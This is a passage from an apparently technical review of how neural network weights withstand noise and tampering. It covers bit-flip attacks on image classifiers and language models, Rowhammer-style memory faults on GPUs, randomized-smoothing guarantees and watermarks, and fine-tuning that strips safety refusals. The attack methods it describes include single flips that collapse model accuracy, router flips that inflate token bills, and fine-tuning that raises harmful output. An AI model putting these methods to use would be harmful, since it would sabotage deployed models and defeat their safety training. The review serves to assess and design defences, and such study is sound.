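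Proponents reply that hardening forces an attacker to flip more bits, which matters when the attacker can flip only a few. It can't help in the same way against someone who replaces the whole model file, because that attacker can change any number of bits.

The measured protection also depends on how well the attacker searches for damaging bit flips. An earlier defence stored each weight as one of two values to limit how much a flip could change it. Its designers reported that an attacker needed 541 flips to break a network with about 4.3 million weights. According to Stutz and colleagues, a later attack that aimed for a particular wrong answer needed only 35 flips.

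Stutz and colleagues try to avoid the same outcome by including targeted searches and running many of them. Their results show that an untargeted search can make clipping look harmful by missing how vulnerable the unhardened network is. With 320 flips, an untargeted search, which only raised the loss, brought the unhardened CIFAR-10 network to a test error of 8.54%, against 24.04% for the clipped one, but a targeted search brought the unhardened network to 91.18%.

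The search can still miss better attacks. Its best targeted run reached 35.20% error when it could change any layer of the clipped network, but the search reached 60.76% when confined to the first layer, even though an attacker with access to every layer could make the same flips. Stutz and colleagues also report that an older method, the Bit-Flip Attack, needs 2,253 flips on average to push the network trained on random errors above 90% error. That number is hard to rely on, since their search reaches 80.36% with 640 flips.

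The choice of normalization layer can matter more than the training. The hardened networks above use group normalization, which rescales values using statistics from a single image, while batch normalization uses statistics from many images. After 160 flips found by the Bit-Flip Attack, the clipped network's test error was 89.48% with batch normalization and 14.84% with group normalization. Test error was also higher with batch normalization under random errors, at 18.32% compared with 8.93% for p = 1% and a limit of 0.1, but this smaller gap gives little idea of how much damage an attack can do.

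All these searches also aim to ruin overall accuracy. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for only a single image or phrase has an easier task and can leave the average test score almost unchanged. A test error of 26.22% after 320 flips therefore doesn't show that the network can resist that kind of attack.

### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Büchel and colleagues' networks for the three tasks have at most about 500,000 weights, and Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has 5.5 million. The translation network and the LSTM from Sun and colleagues show that hardening isn't limited to images, but both are small and old compared with today's language models.

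Hardening could work better or worse at a larger scale. Large language models have many more weights over which to spread computation, but ordinary training can still leave a model dependent on a single super weight. Clipping during training would directly address this dependence, provided that a clipped model can learn as well as an ordinary one.

Another obstacle is the extra computation this training requires. Random-error training runs each batch through the network twice. Adversarial bit error training with a ten-step search needs about twelve runs, and the method of Büchel and colleagues multiplies the training time by roughly the number of search steps. They found good results with only one step when they started from an already trained network, which would make the method much faster. But a network trained against a one-step search may still fail against a longer one.

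Results on Tiny ImageNet give some reason for caution even for small networks. Training on random errors raised the test error, measured without any flips, from 36.77% to 42.30%, a much larger increase than on CIFAR-10.

### Average performance and the worst one percent

Yan and colleagues searched for worst-case device errors. Qin and colleagues, summarizing that work, report that methods that raise average accuracy can do surprisingly little for the worst case. This seems to contradict the finding that training with random errors helps protect networks against deliberately chosen bit flips.

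The sizes of the changes may explain the difference. The worst-case search for analog chips can move every weight to the limit of what the hardware allows, so the chosen change is at least as large as typical device noise. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment, the random training errors at p = 2% have about 15 times the Euclidean length of the attack's 640 chosen flips, even if all those flips hit top bits. Noise training may well protect a network against chosen changes much smaller than the noise, but not against those of the same size. None of the experiments described here tested this directly, but it fits both results and the geometric argument.

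In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues train networks to improve a percentile score, such as the 1st percentile, instead of the worst case. During training, they add right-censored Gaussian noise to the weights, drawing values from a bell curve and replacing any above a cutoff with the cutoff itself. With a cutoff of one standard deviation, for example, about 16% of the draws equal the cutoff, and the average shifts from zero to −0.08 standard deviations.

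The cutoff is used because rare, very large draws can dominate training without improving the percentile score. That score reportedly improves by up to 26% over earlier methods, and the chip needs no extra hardware.

Qin and colleagues also describe a hardware method that leaves some weights critical but programs those with special care. It ranks the weights by how much an error in each would raise the loss, which a weight's size predicts poorly. It then checks and corrects the memory cells in that order until the network is accurate enough.

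Both methods suit a manufacturer who can afford to discard the worst 1% of chips. They protect much less against tampering, because an attacker can aim for the 1% that the percentile score ignores or change the weights after the careful programming is done.

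## The view that noise tolerance limits the harm of any small change

A hardened network may survive one attack but still fail when a better search finds a more harmful change. Chen and colleagues argue that noise tolerance comes with a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a certain length, no matter how the change is chosen.

The guarantee rests on randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's score with its average score over many noisy copies. Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers against altered images by adding noise to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest form of the result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their proof assumes nothing about the network, so it also holds when the noise is added to the weights.

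### Two overlapping clouds

Let S(w) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be the average score over all such noisy copies. Then suppose that someone moves the trained weights by a distance r before the noise goes in. The new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The formula does not include the direction of the change or the number of weights.

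The noisy copies form two clouds in weight space, one centred on the original weights and one on the altered weights. If the distance r between the centres is small compared with σ, the clouds nearly coincide. At r = 0.1σ they share 96% of their probability, so the copies' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't fall by more than 0.04. At r = σ they still share 62%. If the score drops sharply nearby, this harms only the copies that land beyond the drop, and a small shift of the centre can't push many more copies past it.

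The exact formula comes from asking which score function would suffer most. Suppose an opponent could design S freely, as long as its average over the original cloud is p. To make the average over the moved cloud as low as possible, the opponent should give high scores only where the moved cloud is thin compared with the original one. If a is the change and v is any point in weight space, the ratio of the two densities at v is

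exp((aᵀ(v − w) − r²/2) / σ²)

This ratio depends only on how far v lies in the direction of a. The worst score function is therefore 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to a, and 0 on the other. For the average to be p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original centre. The moved centre is closer to the boundary by r, so a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of its cloud lies on the side where the score is 1. Any other score function with the same p has an average at least this high around the moved centre.

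In the six-weight network, this guarantee is almost exact. With σ = 0.1, the network answers the input (1, 2) correctly about 83% of the time. The average therefore stays above 0.5 for every change shorter than 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The shortest change that changes the answer from yes to no is also about 0.095 long, because the boundary between the two answers is nearly flat at this scale.

### The radius for a language model

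Chen and colleagues apply the formula to the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B. With σ = 0.003, they put the average score at 0.9 or more. The guaranteed average then falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 260, which is 0.003 times the square root of 7.6 billion. The model thus tolerates random changes roughly 68,000 times as long as the longest deliberate change for which the guaranteed average is at least 0.5. (An appendix to their paper gives σ as 0.03, which is probably a slip, since the model's coding ability collapses at much weaker noise.)

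A better starting average helps, but slowly:

| Length of the change | Guaranteed average from p = 0.9 | From p = 0.99 | From p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.9996 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.997 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Sampling also limits how high a value of p anyone can claim. If 100,000 noisy copies all gave the right answer, they would support a radius of about 3.9σ, or 0.012. A radius of 10σ would take more than 10²³ copies.

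A distance of 0.0038 is tiny for a model of this size. Spread evenly, it moves each weight by about 0.00000004. In the 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits, the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.02 is about 0.00012. An attacker would use up the radius by changing about 1,000 of the 7.6 billion weights by that amount.

The factor of 68,000 equals √d / Φ⁻¹(p), where d is the number of weights. The noise level cancels out. A wider basin increases the guaranteed radius and the tolerated noise in the same proportion, so the factor stays the same, while adding weights increases it.

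### Why a better proof would not help

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without more information. For any change longer than the radius, the guarantee fails for a score function that has the same average p and a flat boundary. Noise tolerance alone can't rule out such a boundary 0.0038 away in a single direction, because a model with one could work perfectly in every other direction and still average 0.9 in the noise test.

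Changing the type of noise would probably not help much either. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares Gaussian noise with the least noise that any method of this kind needs for the same Euclidean guarantee. The gap between the two grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

A stronger guarantee requires knowing more about the network. For example, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) show in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that the bound improves when the classifier is known to be a decision tree. The interval method of Büchel and colleagues uses the structure of a neural network, but it has only worked for very small changes to small networks.

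### How far real updates move the weights

Chen and colleagues measured the length of several changes to Qwen2.5-7B. The last column compares each length with the radius of 0.0038.

| Change | Length | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
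| Difference from the base model | 25.98 | 6,800 |
| Difference from the official long-context version | 152.06 | 40,000 |

Alpaca is a collection of general instructions with answers. Even the shortest update is far outside the radius, and at that distance the guaranteed average is practically zero. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that fine-tuning another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on school mathematics changed 1.198 billion weights by more than a millionth each. The length of that whole update is therefore at least 0.035, which is nine times the radius for Qwen2.5-7B.

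Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region. They argue that it rarely follows the worst direction, so it can go much further without doing harm, and that common updates are shorter than the noise the model tolerates. That is a reasonable conjecture about well-meant training, but the theorem does not prove it. One of their own examples, the update that turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into a DeepSeek model, doesn't fit, because its length is 359 and they give the size of the basin as 251.

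An update's length is also a poor guide to its harm, since the shortest update in the table comes from the data that made the model stop refusing. If the model's refusals collapsed in that run, the true limit for the model without noise is at most 0.071. The guaranteed radius would then be no more than about 18 times smaller than the true limit, and would seem to reflect a property of the model more than a weakness of the proof.

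Chen and colleagues argue that a large enough model could learn new tasks without leaving the guaranteed region. Larger models have wider basins, which increases the region's radius. Learning theory also suggests that a model with d weights can learn a task of complexity k within a distance of roughly √(k/d), which shrinks as d grows. They do not claim that current models are large enough, and their argument contains no constants from which to estimate the size required.

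With p at 0.9, the noise level would have to rise from 0.003 to 0.055 to cover the update from training on harmful requests, and to about 2.5 to cover the update from training on Alpaca at the higher learning rate. Going from 7 to 32 billion weights did not quite double the width of the basin. An attacker can also keep training until the weights leave the basin, however wide it is.

### What the guarantee covers

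The theorem applies to the average score over noisy copies of the model, so its protection requires running the model with noise. Someone who steals or replaces the weights has no reason to add noise. Without it, the altered model could score zero even if nearly all noisy copies of it score 1. The guarantee can therefore hold for a model whose score drops sharply when its weights change slightly in the worst directions.

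Raising the noise level σ lengthens the radius but lowers the starting average, and past a certain point the second effect outweighs the first. Chen and colleagues suggest using a single noisy copy instead of averaging many, and found that this gave similar results. The theorem they cite in support requires the score to change smoothly with the weights. A count of right and wrong answers changes in jumps, so the theorem gives no useful limit for it.

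As with bit flips, an average can hide a targeted failure. If the guaranteed safety score is 0.83, the model may fail completely on 17% of the harmful requests in the test. The owner could apply the theorem to each request separately, but only for requests known in advance, and would have to sample noisy copies for each one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a single very large change. In an 8-bit layer with a range of ±0.1, flipping the top bit of one weight moves the weights about 26 times as far as the radius, and flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight can move them vastly further. Lee and colleagues use other kinds of noise to prove a guarantee against attackers who can alter only a few coordinates, but by any amount. They tested it on images and molecules, and nobody has yet shown that a large network would keep working with the noise this guarantee would require in its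 weights.

### Pre-training with noisy weights

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a wider basin reduces forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. They used their 127-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. At every training step, they added fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights, computed the gradient at the noisy weights and applied it to the clean weights.

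In a run of 300,000 steps, the model trained with noise had a slightly higher loss on web text than one trained with AdamW, a standard method (2.97 against 2.94). After both models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, the model trained with noise had the lower loss (3.37 against 3.49). Both learned the new task at nearly the same rate.

Shorter runs of 40,000 steps also tested two competing methods: sharpness-aware minimization, with a short or a long step up the slope, and continuous dropout, which multiplies values inside the network by random factors. The table gives the loss on the original web text, first with noise in the weights and then after fine-tuning on other web pages or on mathematics. The numbers 1.1 and 2.8 are how far fine-tuning moved the weights.

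| Pre-training | Unchanged | Noise of 0.025 | Web pages, 1.1 | Web pages, 2.8 | Mathematics, 1.1 | Mathematics, 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 4.62 | 4.90 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 6.71 |
| Sharpness-aware, short step | 3.06 | 4.04 | 5.29 | 8.18 | 3.65 | 7.48 |
| Sharpness-aware, long step | 3.08 | 3.57 | 3.26 | 5.86 | 3.19 | 4.21 |
| Light dropout | 3.06 | 3.45 | 6.73 | 9.44 | 4.25 | 10.27 |
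| Heavy dropout | 3.23 | 3.36 | 4.23 | 7.11 | 3.54 | 6.15 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.26 | 3.37 | 5.35 | 3.29 | 3.82 |

Weight noise clearly reduces forgetting compared with AdamW, and at the longer distance it beats every other method. At the shorter distance, sharpness-aware training with a long step does slightly better, although it needs twice the computation per step. The shorter distance is probably closer to normal use, given that real fine-tuning on Alpaca raised AdamW's loss only to 3.49. (Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the 40,000-step models on Alpaca, but the AdamW results nearly repeat its results under noise, which may be a copying error.)

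The paper describes a strict correspondence between tolerating noise and resisting forgetting, but the correspondence in its results is looser. The model trained with light dropout tolerated noise much better than the one trained with AdamW, yet it forgot far more after fine-tuning on web pages. Heavy dropout did better than long-step sharpness-aware training under noise but worse in all four fine-tuning comparisons. Forgetting must therefore also depend on something other than noise tolerance.

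Well-meant fine-tuning can also do more harm than random noise. Noise of 0.025 moves this model's weights a distance of about 280. Fine-tuning that moved them only 2.8 raised the loss more in every row.

The experiment didn't test these models against harmful fine-tuning, a search for the worst direction or flipped bits, so it doesn't show whether noise in pre-training protects against an attacker. The smoothing theorem doesn't answer this either, because it applies only to scores between 0 and 1, and the loss has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues hope to repeat the experiment with 7 billion weights.

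### Watermarks that survive small changes

The same mathematics applies more naturally to watermarks, which help an owner prove that somebody has copied a model. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, for example a fixed label for any picture with certain text on it. An independently trained model would rarely give the same answers. A thief may try to remove the watermark by changing the weights.

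In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) give what they believe is the first guarantee that a watermark survives any change to the weights up to a given Euclidean length. To check a suspect model, the owner makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of each, and takes the median of their accuracies on a secret set of inputs. After a change of length r, this median is at least as high as the Φ(−r/σ) percentile was before the change, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If r equals σ, that is about the 16th percentile. The guarantee holds even if the thief's change isn't random, because the owner adds the noise during the check.

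To raise that percentile, Bansal and colleagues train the network on the secret inputs with noise in its weights, increasing σ in steps up to 1. For ResNet-18 and pictures marked with text, they guarantee the following accuracy on the secret inputs:

| Length of the change | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| MNIST | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

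The mark lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. The radius of 1 is hard to compare with 0.0038 because the two networks may have weights on very different scales. The damage from a deliberate attack gives a better comparison. On CIFAR-10, a gradient search reduced ordinary accuracy to 67.1% with a change of length 1.0 and to 8.4% with one of length 1.8. The guarantee therefore covers more than half the distance at which the attack ruined the network.

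Bansal and colleagues conclude that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless because a change that large would make the model worthless. This is true only if the weights move in the most damaging direction, and a thief who wants to keep the model useful will choose a less damaging one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the first pass through the data during fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.93 at a higher one.

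The mark often lasts well beyond its guarantee. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate, accuracy on the secret inputs was still 100% with noise averaging. Without averaging it was 10.94%, about chance, so the noisy check can detect a mark that a check without noise would miss. A stronger attack, which trained on the original model's answers with an added penalty on the weights, removed the mark and brought the averaged accuracy to 0%.

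Two later papers extend the guarantee. *IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) shows that existing marks are weaker against worst-case weight changes than people had thought, and applies smoothing to fingerprints as well as watermarks. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) addresses changes that alter each weight by no more than a set limit. In a network with d weights, such a change can have a Euclidean length of √d times the limit, so the Gaussian guarantee becomes meaningless for large networks. The paper replaces Gaussian averaging with another form of smoothing to avoid this dependence on d.

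In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They first tested an existing mark. Random changes had to reach 0.009 per weight to weaken it noticeably, while deliberately chosen changes of 0.0003 were enough. Their own method puts more noise into the layers that fine-tuning moves most and less into the others, keeping the total the same. This raises the guaranteed radius, measured in units of the noise, from 0.81 with equal noise in every layer to 1.48. To check a suspect model, the owner still needs a copy of its weights, which a thief who only sells access to the model can withhold.

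## When the attacker flips a few stored bits

The smoothing guarantees and Sun and colleagues' argument about steep directions both cover small changes to the weights. An attacker who tampers with a running machine's memory can flip only a few bits, but one flip may change a weight enormously. Whether the earlier arguments apply to this attacker depends first on how the computer stores the weights.

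### How far one flip moves a weight

Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight smaller than 1 multiplies it by a fixed factor, which grows very quickly with the number of exponent bits. Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as an integer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The table shows the effect on a weight of 0.02.

| Format | Effect of the flip | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, or 16-bit with 8 exponent bits | multiplies by 2¹²⁸ | about 7 × 10³⁶ |
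| 16-bit with 5 exponent bits | multiplies by 2¹⁶ | about 1,300 |
| 8-bit with 4 exponent bits | multiplies by 2⁸ | about 5 |
| 8-bit integer with a range of ±0.1 | subtracts about 0.1 | about −0.08 |

The integer flip leaves the weight within its layer's normal range, but the 32-bit flip makes it so large that it outweighs everything else the layer computes.

An accident can do this too. One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so the chance that n random flips in a 32-bit network hit at least one is

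1 − (31/32)ⁿ

which reaches 50% at n = 22. In a 16-bit format, 11 flips are enough. A network may therefore tolerate Gaussian noise very well and still fail under random bit errors.

### One flip in a 32-bit network

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured the harm from single bit flips in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than 10% of its accuracy. They tested every bit of every weight in the smallest networks, but only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly sampled weights in each of the largest.

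In 18 of the 19 networks, between 41% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network had at least one weight where flipping one bit reduced accuracy by more than 90%. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared the two flip directions, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Weights smaller than 2 have a 0 in the top exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights are that small.

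The share is close to half because huge positive weights pass huge values on to the next layer, while huge negative weights usually produce negative values, which the ReLU removes. In the remaining network, which used a function that lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable. When Hong and colleagues capped each layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, at the highest value it had produced on ordinary images, the vulnerable share fell from 47% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. In VGG-16 it fell from 41% to 12%.

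These results suggest that the damage depends much more on how far the flip moves a weight's value than on which weight is flipped. If so, the attacker needs to know very little. In VGG-16, flipping the top exponent bit of a random weight would reduce accuracy by more than 10% about 42% of the time. Flipping a random bit would do so about 1.3% of the time, so roughly 52 random flips would give an even chance of such a loss.

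Hong and colleagues tried storing the weights as 8-bit integers in only one network, a small digit classifier called LeNet5, and the share of vulnerable weights there fell from 49% to zero.

### Thirteen flips in an 8-bit network

Even if no single flip can break an 8-bit network, a few well-chosen ones may. In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18 to guessing on ImageNet by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits (the median of five attempts). Its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 0.1%, compared with 69.8% for the 32-bit original. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 flips each, and AlexNet needed 17.

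As a control, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. One bit in eight is a top bit, so these flips would have changed about 12 top bits, almost as many as the 13 chosen flips could have. Unless the chosen flips fell in layers with much wider ranges, the random flips moved the weights about as far. The effect on an 8-bit network therefore depends heavily on which weights change. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made equal changes with different signs.

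The gradient shows which weights matter. The predicted change in loss from a flip is the weight's gradient times the distance the flip would move the weight. If the first layer of the six-weight network uses 8-bit integers with a range of ±1, flipping a top bit lowers a positive weight by about 1 and raises a negative weight by the same amount.

| Weight | Slope of the loss | Movement | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
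|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| w₂ | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| w₃ | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| w₄ | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

The gradient's predictions of the damage are poor because flipping a top bit changes a weight by a large amount, but they rank the four flips correctly. An attacker only needs the ranking, so the gradient can still be useful when the change is too large for it to predict the damage accurately.

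Using fewer bits per weight didn't protect the networks that Rakin and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10. They tested four networks with 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. Most attempts took fewer than 20 flips, with no clear trend across the three bit widths.

### Language models

A few bit flips can ruin a language model's accuracy, even though it has far more weights over which to spread its work. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an earlier attack in which three flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to 0%.

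In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. In the 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits, the models scored between 53% and 77% before the attack, and all of them scored 0% after a single flip. Guessing would give 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped answering in the required form.

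Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept a weight between the lowest and highest weights of its own layer, partly because huge values can crash the program and reveal the attack. Changing a single weight within that range was enough to damage a model, which suggests that these models depend heavily on a few individual weights, as the work on super weights also found. Many of the damaging flips in Llama 3.1 8B were in one matrix, but when Guo and colleagues excluded it from the search, they still found 18 elsewhere.

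They tested the 100 most promising bit flips for each model and counted how many could each, alone, push its MMLU score below the level of random guessing. The table compares 16-bit models with 8-bit versions. The last column includes flips in the small groups of weights that the 8-bit versions keep in a 16-bit format.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit, integers only | 8-bit, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
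| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Storing weights as integers leaves fewer damaging flips among the candidates, but an attacker needs only one. Only Gemma withstood every individual flip to its integer weights on this test, and five flips brought it down to 4%. When the attacker could also flip its 16-bit weights, it was as vulnerable as the fully 16-bit version. Across MMLU and a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a single flip to an integer weight succeeded in 11 of 14 cases, and the rest took between three and seven flips.

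Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs on only 100 test questions, and they seem to have used the same questions to select the flips. These limitations can't explain a fall from 70% to 0%, and the damage carried over to other tests. Flips selected on MMLU also reduced Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to 0% on film reviews and school mathematics. On ARC-Easy, however, the two models still scored 32% and 41%, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing.

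In mixture-of-experts models, an attacker can also target the router, a small component that selects a few of many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* describes flips in the router's weights that keep it from selecting the experts most active at the end of a text. The model then keeps writing, and a customer who pays by the token gets a much larger bill. The answers largely keep their meaning, so a test that measures only accuracy could miss the damage almost entirely. Across attacks that flipped bits or switched experts off directly, the output was up to 87 times as long. Switching off 50 random experts lengthened it far less.

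The effect also depends on the model's design. In some mixture-of-experts models, switching off a few experts in a single layer is enough to make the model keep generating text when it would normally stop. In others, several layers together determine when the text ends.

### Counting flips

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) show in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* that the number of flips needed to break a network can be a misleading measure of its tolerance. They trained the same image classifier, VGG-11, five times from different random starting weights and attacked each version five times. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five versions.

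| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 4 |
| 50% | 7 to 9 |
| 25% | 13 to 20 |
| 11% | 43 to 113 |

Researchers usually report the last row, since 10% is the accuracy of random guessing. But a classifier with 25% accuracy is already useless for most purposes, so most of the flips only make a broken network slightly worse. The results also vary most in this range. If a defence raised the number of flips from 43 to 80, the improvement could be due entirely to chance differences in the starting weights.

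Hector and colleagues recommend limiting the number of flips in advance or reporting several levels of accuracy. Stutz and colleagues set such a limit, which makes their results easier to interpret. Hector and colleagues also ask researchers to report how they trained the network. In a classifier with only fully connected layers, a tenfold change in the training step size changed by about 45 the number of flips needed to reduce the network to guessing.

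The weight distribution can also distort the count of flips needed. One published VGG-11 needed only about 10. Each of its layers had a single outlier near 3 among weights close to zero, so flipping any weight's top bit changed that weight by a very large amount.

A weak search for bits to flip can make a network look more robust than it is. Hector and colleagues built a small network with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected ones. The standard attack concentrated on the last layer, where the gradients were largest. Confining the attack to the first layer brought accuracy down to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. Stutz and colleagues also found that a narrower search could do more damage.

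The same problem affects work on language models. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 94% on film reviews after 500 flips. The researchers who ran it concluded that language models tolerate such attacks fairly well, but their method could flip only sign bits. Guo and colleagues reduced the same model's score to 0% with one flip of their own choosing.

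### Which bits real faults can reach

Rakin et al. and Guo et al. flipped bits in software, where they could choose any bit. An attacker has far fewer choices in real memory. The best-known way to flip bits there is Rowhammer, which accesses one row of memory cells so often that it disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows. Only the weakest cells flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip.

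Hong and colleagues simulated attacks using a database of weak cells in 12 real memory modules. In one test, the attacker had no control over where the flips landed in the memory of the program running VGG-16. The model lost more than 10% of its accuracy in 24 of 25 trials on the module with the most cells that flip from 0 to 1, but in only one of 25 on the module with the fewest. The average across modules was 15.6 of 25 trials. The program crashed in only 6 of 300 trials, presumably because the model's weights fill most of its memory.

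Researchers have also broken networks through real memory faults. Karamat and colleagues report that one such attack on 8-bit and similar networks needed 2 to 24 bit flips across 11 designs.

Large models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight, across four sections of the memory. Some could change the top exponent bit of weights in the 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits. One flip lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

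The eight flips correspond to 16 per gigabyte. Three further attacks on the same kind of card produced between 18 and 758 per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reached 114,488 per gigabyte, and 377,552 on a related card, the A5000. All of these counts are from cards with error correction switched off. Error correction would have repaired nearly all of the flips.

Even at the highest of these rates, an attacker can't flip most bits. A gigabyte contains about 8.6 billion bits, so on the A6000 about one bit in 75,000 can flip. Guo and colleagues found 53 flips that would each break the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B. If the model were at a random place in the A6000's memory, the chance that any of those 53 bits fell on a weak cell would be below 0.1%. Top exponent bits are much easier to hit because every weight has one. A gigabyte of 16-bit weights contains over 500 million of them,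 and about 7,000 would be on weak cells, though some of those cells may flip only from 1 to 0.

The estimate for Qwen3-1.7B understates the risk if the attacker can influence where the model is stored in memory, as Lin and colleagues assume in their 2025 work. The limit on the number of changes may not hold either. In their 2026 attack, Lin and colleagues also used bit flips to gain control of the whole system, and an attacker with that control could presumably rewrite any number of weights.

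### Consequences for the four views

The experiments support Sun and colleagues' view that tolerance to noise is little evidence of protection against tampering, although their geometric explanation accounts for only part of the results. It fits the 8-bit ResNet-18, which withstood 100 random flips but not 13 chosen ones. In a 32-bit network, one flip can change a weight so much that the direction of the change hardly matters, and a test with small Gaussian noise doesn't predict even the effect of random flips.

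Model size also affects tolerance to noise and tolerance to tampering differently. Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models tolerate more noise per weight, yet one flip broke the Qwen3 models at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The number of damaging flips in the 16-bit versions didn't fall steadily with size either. The comparison is imperfect because the two model families differ, but it provides no evidence that the redundancy that protects large models from noise also protects them from an attacker.

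Integer formats are useful for hardening networks through training, and Stutz and colleagues' encouraging results all come from networks that use them. Guo and colleagues attacked ordinary language models. Their results show that integer formats alone aren't enough, but not what clipping or training with bit errors would achieve at that scale. Rakin and colleagues found no benefit from training with one chosen flip per batch, whereas Stutz and colleagues used many more flips and found a benefit.

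The results especially undermine the hope that a wide basin will limit the harm. Chen and colleagues measured such a basin in Qwen2.5-7B, and Guo and colleagues broke a model of the same name by flipping one bit. This doesn't contradict the smoothing theorem, because a single flip can easily move a weight farther than the theorem's guarantee covers.

These attacks are less of a problem for checks on the stored weights, because an exact comparison with a trusted copy would reveal a single flipped bit. A looser check for weights outside their usual range would miss the flips that Guo and colleagues found. The exact comparison would also have to cover the weights in the running machine's memory, because a memory fault can leave the file on disk unchanged.

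## When the attacker retrains the model

Someone who downloads a model's published weights faces none of the physical limits of a memory attack. They can change every weight, compute gradients on any data they like and keep training until the model behaves as they want. They also run the result on their own machine, so the developer can't restrict access or filter its inputs and outputs, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, and any protection has to be in the weights.

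This attacker usually wants to remove or add one behaviour, such as the refusal of harmful requests, and keep everything else the same. This is possible even in the six-weight network. For the inputs (1, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 0), its outputs are 0.5, 1.5 and −3. Raising w₄ from −0.25 to 0 changes the first output to −0.5, which means no, and leaves the other two unchanged.

Large networks allow far more such changes, because holding even a million outputs fixed rules out only a tiny share of the billions of directions in which their weights can change. The attacker doesn't have to work out which remaining direction to use, because fine-tuning on suitable data finds one. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

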